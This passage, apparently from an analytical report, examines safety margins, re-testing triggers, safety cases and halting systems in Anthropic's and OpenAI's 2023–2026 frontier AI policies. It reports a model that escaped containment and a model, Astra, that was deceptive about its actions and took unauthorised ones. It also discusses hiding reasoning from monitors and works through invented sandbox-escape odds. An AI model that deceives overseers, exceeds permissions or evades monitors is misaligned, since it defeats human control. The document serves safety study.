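Anthropic allowed separately for missed elicitation by counting a model as dangerous if additional post-training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, could make it so. It also promised to test every three months for gains from fine-tuning and tools. The policy therefore addressed every term in the margin condition. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer or a test after every doubling. Testing after every doubling would leave a factor of 3 instead of 1.5.

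Anthropic was using the fourfold and three-month rules in practice by May 2024, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It hoped dangerous abilities would follow smooth scaling laws, so that it could predict when they would appear. But it acknowledged that it could not guarantee that it would elicit everything a model could do. It saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it, which makes the elicitation term hard even to define.

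Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the public change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

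A developer has to know what a dangerous ability looks like in a model with a sixth of the effective compute, which is hard. As with the Delphi models on school mathematics, a test of the ability itself might show nothing until the buffer was gone. The developer would need to test for a precursor, but Barnett and Thiergart's three patterns show that a precursor may appear too late or not at all.

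### From a number to an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as one reason for a full assessment. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

Anthropic's policy required a full assessment to establish that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The margin therefore did not have to cover such surprises, even though post-training is one of the main ways abilities jump. However, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it.

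The 2025 policy also used task length as an early trigger. Anthropic had two thresholds for automating AI research, and treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint on the way to both. By this reasoning, a model that had not reached the checkpoint could not have reached either threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In version 3.0, the company acknowledges that it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, retains capability thresholds and requires regular risk reports, but has neither a numerical buffer nor the fourfold rule.

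| Policy | Growth between assessments | Missed elicitation | Error and surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Post-training that costs up to 1% of training | What remains of a sixfold buffer |
| 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Effort to match likely attackers | Informal estimates, with surprising post-training advances excluded |
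| July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it concluded that the science of evaluations was too immature to support one. That reason is sound, since a buffer nobody can measure offers false precision. But outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had kept to the old rule, whereas they cannot easily tell whether an unstated margin has shrunk from one model to the next. Anthropic had recognised the advantage of a stated rule in 2024, when it wrote that setting thresholds in advance, even somewhat crude ones, helps a company resist commercial pressure to relax them.

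A developer can also act early without setting a numerical margin. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it already had difficulty ruling out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, so it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. Both companies acted because they had become less certain that a model was below the threshold, so the size of the margin depended on their own judgement of when doubt had become serious.

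### What should a margin measure?

A developer can state a margin in terms of what goes into a model, such as training computation, or what the model can do, such as the length of tasks it completes. The developer knows the computation for a training run before it starts and can measure the prediction error during the run. But neither computation nor prediction error shows directly whether a model can break into a network.

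Measures of what a model can do come later and cost more. They can reflect all four sources of a jump (larger training runs, post-training, scaffolding and inference-time compute), but only as far as the testers use them. If an attacker later builds a better scaffold, a horizon measured with the old one is out of date.

| Unit | Ordinary growth over six months | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Threefold, if it grows ninefold a year | Better scaffolding and inference-time compute |
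| Capability index | About 7 points on Epoch's index | A large gain in one dangerous ability |
| Task length | 2.8-fold to 4.2-fold | Abilities the testers did not bring out, and growth beyond the longest tasks |
| Prediction error on text | No steady rate, since OpenAI's fell unusually fast in 2026 | Most gains made after pretraining |

The ninefold rate comes from an example in Anthropic's July policy and is not a measurement.

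An index is convenient for comparing general progress, but it makes a poor trigger on its own because one ability can jump while the average stays on trend, as happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Task length is easier to relate to harm because an attack also takes a certain amount of skilled work. It is most useful when the tasks resemble that work, but METR's suite consists of ordinary technical tasks. Its measurements also become unreliable above 16 hours, so evaluators can tell whether a model has reached a trigger set at 4 or 5 hours, but not one set at 30.

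Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two kinds of measure. It estimated effective compute from automated tests in areas relevant to serious harm, so that better post-training could count as extra compute. This was a reasonable compromise, but the estimate then depended on the same tests and had the same gaps in elicitation.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposed capability limits are based partly on prediction error. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for them in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the systems that monitor chains of thought.

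Pachocki measures prediction error by perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki published approximate figures for several OpenAI models and described what each could do. The third column converts the figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability each model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

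| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but he expects it to be transformative |

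The differences are small for such large changes in ability. If a limit were set at 0.70, an error of 0.03 would cover half the distance from the mathematics model to the limit. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A developer can therefore use perplexity to predict that a new ability is likely, but not to decide how much margin to leave below a particular dangerous ability.

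Pachocki argues for using prediction error because it has remained useful while benchmarks have become outdated. Tests suited to GPT-2 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, but prediction error has kept falling as models have become more capable. Using it also doesn't require evaluators to guess which ability will emerge next. His argument has some support from the links already found between prediction error and both performance after reinforcement learning and unwritten reasoning.

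He acknowledges its weaknesses. Perplexity does not reflect gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years. Developers also use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and the Greek news site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

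Another weakness is that perplexity has an unknown floor, because some text is impossible to predict. If the floor is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the error a model could still eliminate. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. A fixed margin in this unit would therefore provide less protection over time.

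OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Infocom, they want to adjust the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows but don't say who would enforce them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a similar criticism from Reuters that Pachocki does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

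Until developers agree on a number, the proposal provides no margin. The limit would also have to be below the point where monitoring fails, and OpenAI's tests suggest monitoring has already become less reliable for some kinds of misconduct.

### Gains that the unit does not register

After a model's release, someone could build a scaffold like Naptime that greatly improves the model's hacking ability without changing its training compute or perplexity. A margin measured in either unit would appear unchanged. Defenders of margins reply that a developer can use several units and act when any one of them reaches its trigger. Anthropic combined effective compute and calendar time this way, and Pachocki wants perplexity to be one of several measures.

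Combining units helps with gains that at least one of them captures. But calendar time is a weak substitute for a measure of scaffolding progress, because six months count the same whether scaffolding has improved by 10% or tenfold. The developer still has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. It could base this allowance on the largest gains from past scaffolds, but those gains varied greatly between models, as they did with Naptime.

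### Margins based on past growth

Critics can also object that a margin based on the usual rate of growth will fail in the case it is meant for, a capability jump. In the earlier threshold model, which uses invented numbers, ordinary growth between tests has a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3, so a margin of 11 points would fail in 1% of intervals. If each interval also has a 10% chance of a jump that averages 12 points, the same margin fails in about 7% of all intervals and 63% of those with a jump.

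In this example, widening the margin to almost 16 points brings the chance of failure back down to 1%. If jumps happen in only one interval in fifty, about 13 points are enough. To calculate the margin, the developer has to supply the probability and size of a jump, and past data provide little evidence about either. A wider margin is still worth having because it also protects against ordinary growth combined with a poor test, which may be a more common problem than a jump.

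Better forecasts could replace some of the guesswork. If the hinting method worked for dangerous abilities, a developer could use it to set a margin for jumps that come from scale.

A developer can also rely less on forecasts by measuring growth as it happens. Prediction error is available throughout pretraining, so a developer could stop a run when the error reaches an agreed value, without waiting for the next scheduled test. The margin would then need to include very little for growth during pretraining. The developer would still need to know which value was safe and to allow for any capability gains after pretraining.

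A margin can also prove too small if AI speeds up its own development. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but 81-fold if AI doubles the pace of progress. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace, so a sixfold buffer would be enough only at the normal pace. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that progress in alignment and monitoring would keep up.

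Developers would therefore need to widen their other margins before AI research accelerates. Anthropic's July policy makes this easier because its threshold for automated research is met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the pace. But Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and has revised it twice since February.

### False alarms and cost

Wide margins make developers act long before a model is dangerous. In the 40-hour example, a developer that tests every six months at the four-month doubling time has to act at 4.7 hours. If the tests are accurate and growth follows the trend, its models will take about 12 more months to reach 40 hours. During that year, the developer pays for safeguards, delays products or turns away customers to prevent harm that its models can't yet do.

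Anthropic planned for such false alarms in 2023. If a test result reached its trigger before the necessary protections were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would design new tests and update its policy before continuing. This is a sensible way to correct a mistake, but a company under commercial pressure could also use it to explain away an inconvenient result. After several false alarms, staff might also take the next alarm less seriously.

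A developer can make a wide margin less burdensome by keeping its response proportionate. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to begin with a test that was easy to run, such as multiple-choice questions, and run the more laborious ones only if a model did well. The July 2026 policy suggests that earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible, although Anthropic has not yet added any. A developer could use a wide margin for light precautions, such as extra monitoring and fewer permissions, and a narrower one for stopping a training run. This would suit dangers that build up gradually, but a sudden jump could pass both triggers between two tests, leaving the developer with only the light precautions in place.

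A company that leaves a wide margin may also lose ground to one that leaves a narrow margin. Anthropic gave a similar reason for separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI maintains that shared standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind. Both arguments are plausible and favour common margins over voluntary ones, but they also serve companies that want to keep training until their competitors agree to stop.

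## When should a model be tested again, and what should follow a failed test?

A safety margin has to last until the next test, which a developer can schedule by date, by progress in training, or in response to events. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that the companies typically planned tests during training and both before and after deployment.

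### Dates, checkpoints and events

A calendar rule is the easiest for outsiders to check, and it works even if nobody notices that anything has changed. But it doesn't adjust to how fast a model is improving, as a checkpoint rule does by tying tests to the training itself. OpenAI's first safety framework required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's early rule required them after every fourfold increase. If a run raised effective compute 16-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger four rounds of tests and Anthropic's two. Neither rule would require tests after training ended, when people may still build better scaffolds or pay for more computation.

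An event rule can respond within days, but only if somebody notices the event. Suppose important changes happen at random times, and the developer starts a test as soon as it notices one. The average wait for fresh results is then

average delay = *T* + (1 − *q*) × *I* / 2

where *T* is the time a test takes, *I* is the interval between scheduled tests, and *q* is the share of important changes that the developer notices. With two-week tests every six months and no attention to events, the average delay is 15 weeks. If the developer notices four changes in five, the delay falls to 4.6 weeks, nearly as short as with monthly tests (4.2 weeks). The scheduled tests remain useful for the change that nobody noticed.

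### Events that should reopen a safety case

Six kinds of event can undermine an inability argument without anyone having made a mistake in the original tests.

| Event | Claim about limited ability that it affects | Claim about monitoring or containment that it affects |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training | The model still fails the proxy tasks | The model cannot control what it writes in its reasoning |
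| New tools or scaffolding | Testers brought out the model's best performance | The model can act only through the channels the developer listed |
| Larger inference budget | The model failed for lack of skill, not lack of time | The model cannot search long enough to find a way out |
| Wider access | The red team was as good as the people who will use the model | The model cannot reach valuable systems or persuade the people who run them |
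| An incident | The red team found all the important ways to cause harm | The safeguard that failed is beyond the model's ability to defeat |
| An outside discovery | The proxy tasks and elicitation methods were good enough | The monitor or enclosure has no weakness that the model can use |

To apply such a list, a developer has to record exactly what it tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind safety case and found it unclear where the tested system ended and whether it matched the system people would use, which might have tools and accumulated context. If the case doesn't specify the tools, nobody can tell whether adding one should reopen it. Accumulated context is harder to handle because it grows a little with each task, so there may be no obvious event to trigger a test.

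Developers change their products constantly, so a full assessment after every change would be impractical. They can run a quick test first, then a full assessment if the quick test shows a capability gain or the change is large. The safety case should state in advance what counts as a large change, because a team that wants to release an update has a reason to call it minor.

### Dynamic safety cases

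A dynamic safety case is one that people keep updating with evidence from the system's operation. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case may be false.

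For each claim, the developer chooses a measurement, a value that would contradict the claim, and a response. For example, the claim that a model cannot control its written reasoning could be tested by its score on CoT-Control, with a limit of 30%. On medium-length reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed under the limit. Astra scored about twice the limit, so the claim and every part of the safety case that relied on it would have lost support before anyone caught the model hiding anything.

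Engineers disagree about how strongly one bad reading should count. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats a claim as refuted as soon as its indicator crosses the limit, and contrasts this with counting events during operation and gradually revising the estimated probabilities. Suppose a model runs 1,000 times without escaping, then escapes once. A standard gradual estimate of the chance of escape per run would rise from about 0.1% to 0.2%, which still looks low, but the claim that the model *cannot* escape is now false. Immediate refutation therefore suits inability arguments better, although it causes more false alarms when the indicator is noisy.

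Indicators are harder to choose for AI than for many older technologies. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of running off the side of the runway each time it taxis. Engineers can turn that target into a limit on how often such events occur, but supporting it with 95% confidence would take about three million taxi operations without an overrun. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, so a developer needs indicators that change before a catastrophe happens, such as the number of new escape routes that an attack team finds each month.

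The same paper addresses "practical drift", in which daily operation gradually departs from what people approved. Staff might give one agent an extra permission and connect another to a shared service, and such changes can add up until the enclosure no longer matches its safety case. Someone then has to change the system, the safety case or both so that they match again.

An indicator helps only if the people in charge understand what depends on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes testing whether they do. In one exercise, an expert describes an update to a model already in use, and the decision-maker has to predict which claims it weakens or invalidates. In another, the decision-maker looks for an error planted in the safety case. An executive who fails the first exercise might repair one safeguard after a capability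 jump without fixing two others that depend on the same false assumption.

### One scaffold reopens three claims

Suppose a developer releases a model in January and schedules its next full test for July. In the safety case, the developer claims that the model cannot complete a 32-step network attack, a 40-step escape from its sandbox, or a 50-step task hidden from the monitor. The developer's scaffold makes the model 90% reliable at each step. In March, outside programmers publish a scaffold with a debugger, better error checking and a private notebook, which raises that reliability to 97%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others.

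| Task | Chance of success in January | Chance of success in March |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 32 steps | 3% | 38% |
| Sandbox escape, 40 steps | 1.5% | 30% |
| Secret task, 50 steps | 0.5% | 22% |

The developer's event rule requires a quick test of any widely used new scaffold. Ten attempts at the network attack are enough here, because a single success refutes the claim that the model's ability is limited. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99% with the new scaffold, up from 30% with the old one.

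The other two claims have not yet failed, but the evidence for them came from the old scaffold, so the developer should mark them as unsupported too. It then has to attack its own sandbox with the new scaffold and repeat the monitoring tests. The developer should also check separately whether the monitor can read the notebook, because a monitor that cannot will miss part of the model's planning even if the model is no better at concealment.

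Until those results arrive, the developer could block the new scaffold on its own service, restrict hacking requests, and remove staff permissions that relied on the sandbox. If the monitor turns out to work well once it can read the notebook, the developer can reinstate that claim with the new evidence. The claim about network attacks no longer holds, so the developer needs a different argument for that risk, such as one based on restricted access. If the developer had waited for the July test, it would have kept relying on all three claims for four months after the evidence for them stopped being valid.

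### OpenAI's safety cases and halting system

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to add automated tests that it can run often, alongside slower "deep dives" led by experts. By November 2026, it also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release to outside customers.

The guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28 apply earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another colleague then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

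Two of the guidelines apply when a particular event occurs. Under the first, training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Under the second, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause all related runs when somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The second guideline addresses common-cause failure, because a flaw in one protection is a reason to doubt every run that relies on it.

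OpenAI introduced these guidelines as early practices it was still putting into effect. It now connects them to Control Room, the system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests.

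With this design, when a safety argument fails, OpenAI can trace which jobs relied on it and stop them. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor gives the order, and Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that OpenAI has not specified how long that decision takes. During the September escape, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert, partly because staff were unsure whether they should stop it, which a faster switch would not have resolved.

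OpenAI already had a rule for such doubts. In August, it wrote that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not conclusively identify a highest-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was in that category, staff overran the limit by about two hours. The rule is right to require proof of a false alarm rather than proof of danger, but the delay suggests that staff need to practise it.

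CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has released no figures on how often Control Room stops jobs or how many stops were false alarms. Even after a stop, a job can keep running without new output from the model, so code the model had already written might continue to do damage unless the sandbox contains it.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer to call minor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would follow.

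OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
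- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models while they train.

Depending on the assessment, evaluators may have access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This access could let them notice a jump during training, months before an ordinary test of a finished product. It also lets them examine all three inability arguments together. For instance, METR could compare what a checkpoint can do with what the monitor detects on the same run.

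The evaluators still have to persuade OpenAI to act on their findings. ITPro describes them as investigating and reporting, while the September guidelines give the vetoes to OpenAI's leaders. Publishing the findings adds some pressure, since customers and regulators can ask why a company carried on after a bad report.

### Deadlines in law and codes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, uses both dates and events as triggers. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, training compute or level of user access. They must also update their safety report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples closely match the table above and include further post-training, new tools, more inference-time compute and serious incidents. Developers must update the report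 for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If time horizons continued to double every four months, they would grow eightfold between audits, so a yearly audit is too slow to detect jumps. It is better suited to checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and stopped when its own rules required it. To check this, an auditor needs a record of each trigger, the date it occurred and what staff did next.

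Rules for released models may also not cover the period when employees are the main users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines cover internal deployment more broadly, but the company set them for itself.

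### What re-testing can miss

Testing a finished model or checkpoint can detect a jump only after it has happened, and more frequent checkpoints only shorten the delay. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that developers discover some new capabilities only through tests that resemble real deployment. The enclosure and monitor therefore have to be adequate for a model whose capabilities nobody has measured yet.

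Employees may also use a model long before the public does. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but short for expert work. Other internal uses may go ahead during the wait.

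Repeating an automated test helps only if the test can detect the new ability. Suppose a weekly test has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous gain, and each week's result is independent. Four tests would then have a 94% chance of detecting it. But if the test has no task that needs the new ability, it will miss the gain every week, and the long record of clean results will be misleading. Occasional expert tests with new tasks address this problem, and they matter most when the automated scores look reassuringly steady. The reviewers of DeepMind's case go further, arguing from experience in other safety-critical industries that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment.

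Repeated testing can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and the developer makes a trivial change and retests it after each failure, it has a 23% chance of passing within five tests. A developer should therefore find out why a model failed before testing it again, and the new test should include some tasks that weren't used to fix the model.

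### Did anyone stop in 2026?

Four decisions in 2026 show what made OpenAI and Anthropic slow down.

| Decision | What prompted it | What the company held back | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The attack on Hugging Face, then early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Research runs with code or internet tools, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI restarted jobs individually as they met new security rules |
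| OpenAI, late September | The escape on September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without live internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | Poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra in alignment tests | The model's public release | OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further training |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic planned to begin in January |

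OpenAI's first two pauses are evidence that a developer will stop expensive work after a serious failure. In August it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. However, both pauses followed an escape, and OpenAI had let the July test continue after an alert in June, so they are weaker evidence that a company will stop because of a warning alone.

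GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a failed test with a clear consequence. OpenAI pulled the model after internal tests in which it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and took actions that users had not authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the decision but notes that Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to pull it. The decision would be harder if a model pleased customers and failed only a test of covert sabotage.

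The repair was also different after the September escape. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with better alignment methods, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That addresses the model's tendency to look for a way out as well as the gap it found. Mowshowitz had complained in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that developers tend to respond to misalignment only when it interferes with a planned deployment. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Counting attempts would provide a useful early warning, because strong containment can otherwise hide a model's growing tendency to attempt escape.

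These examples probably overstate how reliably companies act, since outsiders are more likely to hear about a pause than about a failed test that a company explained away. The companies also made these decisions themselves. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and a company with a smaller lead or less money might decide differently. Florida's attorney general has tried to take that decision away from OpenAI, asking a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards.
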